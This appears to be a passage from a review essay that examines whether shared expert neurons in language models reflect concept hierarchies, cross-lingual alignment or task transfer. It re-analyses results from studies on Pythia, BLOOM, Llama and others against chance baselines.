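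The second baseline is the better test of the category, because its groups do share experts. In the first, hardly any of the units that are experts for all of "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red" are also experts for "animal". Such units would presumably be general-purpose, and we would expect general-purpose units to be experts for "animal" too, so this suggests that they don't account for much of the overlap in Pythia at this threshold. However, the average for this baseline would be too low if some groups of four random words had no experts in common and the researchers counted those groups as 0 percent.

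The prompts also instructed the language model not to mention specific types of the concept, so frequent mentions of dogs and cats in the sentences about animals shouldn't explain the overlap.

It is less clear that the result shows a hierarchy. Members of a category generally shared more experts with each other than with the category word. "Motorcycle" and "bicycle", for example, overlapped more with each other than either did with "vehicle". The data could therefore reflect a cluster of related words in which "vehicle" is just another member, and not a central one. One way to check would be to swap the category word with one of the members. If the experts shared by "animal", "dog", "cat" and "horse" were just as likely to be experts for "cheetah", the test wouldn't have found anything special about the category word.

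Fedzechkina and colleagues also didn't test what the shared units do. They considered activating the units that "animal" and "dog" have in common and reading the text the model produced, but decided against it because the result depends heavily on how many units one activates. So the model may hardly use these units to represent the category.

### An early structure that barely depends on size

Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the hierarchy test at several points in training. Averaging their results over the categories gives the following percentages for the real members:

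| Model | Step 512 | Step 4,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 14 | 50 | 67 |
| Pythia-1B | 10 | 60 | 64 |
| Pythia-12B | 5 | 60 | 58 |

(The first figure for Pythia-70M covers nine categories, because the paper gives no result for "animal" at that point.)

At step 1, the averages were all below 0.3 percent, so the words in the sentences don't automatically produce overlap with the category. In the almost untrained 12-billion model, the figure for "colour" was 1.20 percent, so "red", "blue", "green" and "black" must have shared at least 83 experts. Those four words might have shared units because some sentences mention several colours. But almost none of those units were experts for "colour", and the overlap with "colour" appeared only with training.

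Most of the overlap appeared in the first 3 percent of training, and the largest model ended with the lowest average. That order is weak evidence, because the smallest model has so few experts that its percentages are very coarse. Its results for "occupation" and "sport", for example, are 14.29 and 85.71 percent, or one seventh and six sevenths. The correlation with human ratings changed little with model size and was almost the same in the two larger models.

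The number of experts per concept, by contrast, grows with model size, even as a share of all units. The two findings of the 2020 study therefore seem to measure different things. A larger model has more excellent units, but the pattern of which concepts share units is nearly the same as in a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Larger models match human ratings better at high thresholds, but Fedzechkina and colleagues attribute this to the small models' shortage of experts.

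Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain why one model performs better than another. A model with 70 million parameters can have a sensible arrangement of everyday nouns and still be bad at most tasks. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that their test may be too easy to reveal differences between the models, and GloVe's result supports this. A harder test might use concepts that small models confuse, or pairs of words related only through a fact that small models haven't learned.

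### Were the concepts learned together?

Suau and colleagues call the overlap "co-learning", but "shared units" would be more accurate because they measured it only in finished models. A unit that ranks highly for both "chair" and "table" might have become selective for them at the same time, or it might have responded only to "table" until near the end of training. It might also have learned to respond to descriptions of rooms, without representing either object separately. All of these histories could produce an Ω of 0.458.

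Establishing co-learning requires measurements during training, such as those Riemenschneider and Frank made for the same concept in different languages. For different concepts, the Pythia results come closest. In the two larger models, the share of common experts that also served the category stayed around 60 percent from step 4,000 to the end of training. Early in that period, the expert sets for individual concepts were still changing a lot. If "dog", "cat" and "animal" kept sharing units while their expert sets changed, the concepts must often have gained and lost units together.

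That is some evidence that the concepts are learned together, but it doesn't show that learning one helped the model with another. A unit that begins to respond to words about pets will join several concepts' lists at once, even if the model has learned only one thing. A more direct experiment would train a partly trained model further on sentences about chairs and measure how much its predictions improve in sentences about other concepts. If shared units help with learning, predictions should improve more for "table" than for a concept with a low Ω, even after allowing for how often each of those words appears in the training sentences.

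## Does neuron overlap predict transfer between languages and tasks?

If a model transfers between two languages or tasks because it uses the same neurons for both, the amount of overlap should predict how well it transfers. Languages are a good test of this because a word and its translation share a meaning but often nothing else. Several studies measure overlap between languages or tasks, but few compare it with transfer scores.

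### One concept in many languages

Riemenschneider and Frank applied the expert search to 200 OneSec concepts, with the sentences machine-translated into each language they studied. They scored the MLP neurons in checkpoints of BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1, using only 100 of the concepts for the larger model. Few BLOOM checkpoints exist, so they also trained a 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages and saved checkpoints far more often.

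They correlated AP values between languages, compared the top 500 neurons in each language, and computed mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's AP in one language reduces uncertainty about its AP in another.

All three measures rose together as BLOOM-560M trained. The correlations grew substantially between steps 1,000 and 100,000 and barely changed after that. By late training, two languages shared about one sixth of their top 500 neurons on average, mostly in layers 10 to 17. The early layers also held many top neurons, but languages shared few of them, as one would expect of neurons that detect particular words.

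Languages with the same script tended to align more closely, but script wasn't the only influence. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu aligned well although each has its own script. In the 257-million model, Germanic and Romance languages aligned better with each other than with Bantu languages such as Zulu and Swahili, although all use the Latin alphabet. Germanic and Romance languages have many similar words, so spelling could explain part of that result.

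### How much is one sixth?

One sixth of 500 is about 83 neurons. The paper compares this with "more than 200 million MLP parameters", but that figure counts weights. BLOOM-560M has 24 blocks of width 1,024, which gives 98,304 neurons in the expanded MLP layers, or 122,880 if one also counts the outputs that return to the residual stream. Two random lists of 500 would therefore share

500 × 500 / 98,304 = 2.5 neurons,

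or 2.0 with the larger count. The observed overlap is 33 to 41 times the chance level, which is large but much less dramatic than the comparison with 200 million suggests.

The overlap has a Jaccard similarity of 83 / 917 = 0.09. "Chair" and "table" had a similarity of 0.458 in RoBERTa-L, so two related English nouns can share more of their top units than a noun shares with its translation. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the RoBERTa-L lists cover 1 percent of units, while the lists here cover about half a percent.

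Random lists are also too weak a baseline here. The sentences in each language are translations of the same originals, so a neuron that responds to numerals, place names or long sentences will rank them similarly in every language. Comparing "earthquake" in Spanish with "kitchen" in Hindi would show how much overlap general-purpose neurons create, but the paper doesn't report such pairs. Poor translations could instead hide some real overlap, especially for languages with little training text.

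### Spanish neurons and English text

Riemenschneider and Frank's steering experiment shows how the effect of these neurons changed during training. They forced each concept's top 500 Spanish neurons in BLOOM-560M to activate and had the model generate 100 texts per concept from only a start marker. They then used a program to identify the language of each text.

At step 1,000 the model produced mostly punctuation. At step 10,000 it wrote mainly in Spanish, with a lot of English and some Portuguese and Chinese. By step 400,000 most of the text was English. The Spanish neurons for "earthquake" now produced a report of strong earthquakes in Japan, and those for "joy" produced disjointed English about being happy.

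The AP search compared Spanish sentences about earthquakes with other Spanish sentences, so a neuron that responded to Spanish in general would have scored no better than the base rate. The top neurons at step 10,000 were probably tied to Spanish words for the concept, which would explain why forcing them produced Spanish text as well as the concept. By step 400,000, forcing the top neurons still produced the concept, but usually not in Spanish.

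The English output is harder to interpret. A model trained on more English than any other language may well start in English when it has no prompt. The paper doesn't report which languages BLOOM writes in when no neurons are forced, so forcing them may have left that default unchanged.

### Compression or the pull of English?

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the growing overlap to compression. They propose that a model first stores "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately, then merges them into one concept when it runs short of capacity. The rise in mutual information is consistent with this explanation, but also with any other process that makes the model represent languages more similarly.

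If models merge languages because they need to compress what they learn, a model with more capacity should merge them later or less. BLOOM-7B1 has almost 13 times as many parameters as BLOOM-560M, yet the researchers report the same trends in both. The explanation could still be right, because even the larger model may have too little capacity for so many languages. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text and compare when they merge languages.

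The steering results suggest that a language's share of the training text also affects how often the model writes in it. English and Chinese have the largest shares in BLOOM's training text, and the model increasingly wrote in them whichever language the neurons came from. Steering with neurons found from Swahili sentences never produced a notable amount of Swahili, so for Swahili the experiment shows no early language-specific phase. The output language also kept changing after the alignment had settled, so it can evidently change without much change in overlap. French became prominent at step 200,000, and English dominated again at step 400,000.

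However, the 257-million-parameter model was trained on equal amounts of 16 languages and still developed alignment between them, so sharing does not require a dominant language. The two explanations are compatible, since limited capacity could lead a model to share neurons while the most common languages determine which words it attaches to them. Repeating the steering experiment in the balanced model could help separate these effects, but the researchers steered only BLOOM-560M.

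They also chose not to measure transfer scores, arguing that fine-tuning a model in one language and testing it in another can reward superficial cues, such as words the languages share or the usual position of an answer. They wanted to study shared abstractions directly. Their results therefore show that overlap exists and grows, but can't show that languages with more overlap transfer better.

### Overlap and transfer between languages

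Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, compared shared neuron activity with transfer scores in nine models. They ran 100 sentences and their translations through each model and recorded which MLP neurons had activations above zero. Their alignment score is the share of sentences whose pattern of active neurons is closer to that of their own translation than to any other, in both directions. They then fine-tuned the models in one language on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in other languages.

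Languages that aligned better with English on a neuron-based score had higher XNLI scores, with an average correlation of 0.93. A similar score based on sentence embeddings had a correlation of 0.84. The advantage of neurons depends on giving later tokens in a sentence more weight, though. With a plain average over tokens, both methods had a correlation of 0.83. On a test of applying facts learned in one language to another, the weighted correlations were only 0.77 for neurons and 0.75 for embeddings.

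The researchers did not control for how much text in each language the models were trained on. More text should improve both alignment and test scores. If the amount of text had a correlation of 0.9 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. The alignment score also had correlations of 0.95 to 0.96 with three multilingual benchmarks that involved no fine-tuning, so it may mostly reflect how good a model is at each language.

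Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, used overlap to make a practical choice. They asked two models to translate single words between languages, going through a third "bridge" language. One way to choose the bridge was to take the language whose most frequently active neurons overlapped most with those of the source and target. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over translating directly, for the 12 language pairs that don't include English:

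| How the bridge was chosen | LLaMA 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Always English | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Highest Jaccard overlap | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| The researchers' own method | 9.8 | 4.1 |

Choosing a bridge language by neuron overlap did worse than always choosing English in both LLaMA 3 and Mistral. The paper's own method measures how strongly the activity of a bridge language's own neurons depends on the activity of the neurons that the source and target languages share. This method beat English in LLaMA 3 but not in Mistral, and Indonesian was the only source language for which its gains differed from those with English.

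For LLaMA 3, Xu and colleagues list the direct translation accuracy for 15 language pairs and the similarity of each pair, calculated from how often the shared neurons are active. The correlation between accuracy and similarity is 0.58, but it comes from differences between target languages. LLaMA 3 translates well into Japanese and badly into Swahili from almost any language. If we compare only pairs with the same target language, the correlation is −0.22. For example, the model translates into Hebrew better from English than from Arabic, although Hebrew has a similarity of 0.047 with English and 0.470 with Arabic. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that similarity is harmful.

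Comparing parameters instead of neurons gives somewhat better evidence. *X-SNS* (2023) predicts transfer between languages from the similarity of their sub-networks, the parameters that matter most for each language. It reports that this one measure can replace several linguistic features in a predictor. This is evidence that shared structure helps predict transfer, but it doesn't show that selective neurons are the structure that matters.

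### Neurons for a single language

Another approach is to intervene on the neurons. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in other languages while holding the target language's neurons at various values, such as their average on Wikipedia text in that language. They chose these neurons mainly for being active in few languages.

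The interventions didn't help consistently. With these neurons in Llama 3.1, the best settings raised XNLI accuracy from 75.0 to 75.2 percent for Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 percent for Urdu, while every setting lowered it for Vietnamese. On question answering, with neurons chosen by a different method, one setting raised the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56 to 61 percent, but others made performance collapse.

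Mondal and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons in the MLPs worked no better than fine-tuning random ones. But they also trained the attention layers each time, which may have been enough to learn the task whichever MLP neurons they chose.

The search behind this negative result favoured neurons that languages don't share, so the result doesn't rule out a link between overlap and transfer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) instead looks for neurons that move a model's internal state between the region for one language and a region common to several. Some of these neurons are specific to one language and others are used for many, and the paper reports that they are essential for reasoning. They may help to explain how transfer works, but this finding doesn't show that they predict which languages will transfer well.

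### Task-specific neurons

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, make the strongest claim about overlap between tasks. They find a task's neurons by gradient attribution, not by AP. A neuron's score is

|ω × ∂L/∂ω|,

where ω is the neuron's output and L is the loss on the task. This estimates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. A neuron can score highly without being selective for anything a person would recognise.

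They deactivated the top 10 percent of neurons for each of 12 tasks in Llama-2-7B and compared the damage with that from removing random neurons:

| Neurons deactivated | Mean accuracy, six classification tasks | Mean Rouge-L score, six generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Random 10% | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| The task's own 10% | 76.0 | 32.0 |

The neurons matter for their tasks. Leng and Xiong next trained the model on three tasks at a time, updating only those tasks' neurons, and tested it on other tasks. As they trained a larger share of neurons, overlap with the test tasks' neurons usually rose, and so did performance on those tasks. They took this as evidence that overlap contributes to generalisation between tasks.

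The problem is that training more neurons raises both. It gives the model more capacity to learn, and it also makes any two sets of neurons more likely to overlap, until at 100 percent they must be identical. We can estimate this effect. If each task picks 10 percent of neurons at random, the combined set for three tasks covers 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent of them. Two such sets have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.271 / (2 − 0.271) = 15.7 percent. The same calculation for larger shares gives the second column of this table:

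| Neurons chosen per task | Expected by chance | Classification to classification | Classification to generation | Generation to classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.7% | 20.8% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 48.9% | 53.9% | 41.6% | 40.2% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 84.5% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
| 70% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 83.5% | 81.8% |

Set size accounts for most of the rise in overlap. The estimate of chance overlap is probably a little too high, because tasks in the same group are likely to share neurons, which would make their combined sets smaller. The actual overlap may therefore exceed chance by more than the table shows.

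In *SelectInfer*, a paper on running models on small devices, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) found that the top 40 percent of neurons for different tasks overlapped by 24 to 26 percent, and concluded that each task activates its own neurons. If they measured overlap as Jaccard similarity, two random sets of that size would score about 25 percent, so the result would not support their conclusion.

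In a controlled version of their experiment, Leng and Xiong fixed the number of trained neurons and varied how many of them belonged to the test tasks. With 10 percent of neurons trained, raising the overlap from 10 to 100 percent increased performance on classification tasks from 80.2 to 82.2. With half of the neurons trained, performance rose from 81.8 to 83.6. Overlap therefore seems to have an effect that doesn't depend on training more neurons, though they don't report how much results varied between runs.

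The effect is small, however. Without any training, the model averages 52.4 on the three classification test tasks, and most of the improvement over that score already appears at the lowest overlap. The experiment also changes which neurons learn. It shows that training the neurons a test task relies on helps somewhat, but it doesn't test whether naturally occurring overlap predicts which tasks will transfer.

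Overlap also can't predict the direction of transfer. Training on generation tasks improved classification, but training on classification tasks did not improve generation, although the overlap was about the same in both cases. Jaccard similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference.

Leng and Xiong also compared the weights of task-specific neurons. On each test task, models tended to perform better when the weights of that task's neurons were more similar to those of the training task's neurons, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.97. But each correlation uses only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation, so a difference between those two groups could produce most of the correlation.

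### Reusing a prompt for another task

The most direct tests of transfer between tasks use soft prompts, which are learned embeddings placed before the input while the model stays fixed. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a prompt for each of up to 17 tasks and reused it, unchanged, on the others. It also gave the model each prompt without any input text and recorded which MLP neurons were activated in the top three layers. If neuron overlap predicts transfer, prompts should transfer better between tasks whose prompts activate similar neurons.

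Neuron overlap predicted transfer between tasks moderately well. For each target task, one ranking ordered the other tasks by neuron overlap and another by how well their prompts transferred. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.50 in RoBERTa-L and 0.37 in T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. The best measure based on the prompts' embeddings reached 0.45 and 0.34, so neuron overlap was only a slightly better predictor.

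The correlation between neuron overlap and transfer fell as T5 models grew. Su and colleagues suspect that larger models are more redundant, so different prompts can do the same job through different neurons. When they trained three prompts separately for each task and kept only the neurons that all three activated, the correlation in T5-XXL rose from 0.37 to 0.46. This fits their explanation, but it also means that raw overlap could be least useful for predicting transfer in the largest models.

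Neuron overlap appears to predict transfer better when it is measured only on selective neurons. The best support for this comes from *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), which looks for neurons whose activation predicts a task's correct label once the model has the task's prompt. Restricting the overlap measure to these neurons raised its average rank correlation with prompt transfer from 0.53 to 0.71.

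Even so, the measure may mainly reflect task type. Su and colleagues found that prompts usually transferred well between tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment tasks, and poorly between different types. Task type alone might therefore predict transfer nearly as well. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Across 56 task pairs, the similarity of the model's activations correlated with transfer at only 0.31, and task type was a better predictor. Procedural tasks, such as capitalising or repeating a word, transferred among themselves, while tasks that depend on meaning did not. The paper used only ten trials per pair, so its individual transfer rates are imprecise.

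### Transfer without shared neurons

Low overlap doesn't rule out transfer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained sparse classifiers on three question-answering datasets to detect hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B from a few neurons. One pair of datasets shared four selected neurons, another shared one, and the third shared none. Yet a classifier trained on any of the datasets could detect hallucinations in the others. Redundancy could also explain this, because a sparse classifier may keep different neurons from a group of equivalent ones depending on the dataset. These classifiers read the model's activations, so their transfer doesn't show that the model itself would perform better on a new task.

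Overlap can also be misleading because a shared feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. *PULSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to predict how useful an example will be in a prompt. Datasets shared few active features, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.112. When two datasets did share a feature, 44 percent of the time it counted in favour of an example in one and against it in the other. Signs were mixed for 61 percent of the features active in three datasets and 75 percent of those active in all four. Random signs would give 50, 75 and 87.5 percent, so the agreement is only slightly better than chance. An overlap count includes all these features, although many of them would push predictions in the wrong direction on a new dataset.

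### Memorising or generalising

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, use "generalisation" more narrowly, to mean working out an answer instead of repeating one from training. They trained models to add four numbers, but when certain pairs of numbers came at the end, they replaced the sum with a fixed code. On new problems containing those pairs, a model could add correctly or repeat the code. In a second task, a model could infer a colour from the text or repeat the colour it had learned for a name.

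The researchers then found nearly identical inputs that led to different behaviour and compared the activations. The neurons that differed most were in the later layers. On the colour task, shifting their activations switched GPT-2 from memorising to reasoning in 84 percent of cases, but from reasoning to memorising in only 36 percent. In LLaMA 3.2, 92 percent of memorised answers to sums became correct.

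Huang, Fu and colleagues show that researchers can use certain neurons to influence whether a model recalls or computes an answer. They report that the same neurons still worked after they retrained the small add-on weights used for fine-tuning, and that the associations carried over between the two tasks. Some consistency is unsurprising because the retrained versions of LLaMA 3.2 all shared the same frozen base model. They didn't test whether the degree of neuron overlap between tasks predicts how well a model transfers between them.

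### A test on unseen pairs

No published study up to 2026 appears to have fitted a relation between expert-neuron overlap and transfer on some pairs of languages or tasks and then tested it on others. For languages, one could combine Riemenschneider and Frank's AP lists with XNLI scores from the same model. The test should hold out whole languages. Each language appears in many pairs, so if only pairs were held out, a predictor could learn which languages the model handles well. The test should also check whether overlap improves on predictions from script, language family and the amount of training text.

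For tasks, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* already provides the overlap measurements for such a test. In six models, it identifies the 0.1 percent of neurons that most support each task and checks whether these neurons overlap more between tasks in the same group than between tasks in different groups. Adding transfer scores for the same pairs of tasks would show whether overlap still predicts transfer within a group, where knowing the type of task no longer helps predict it.
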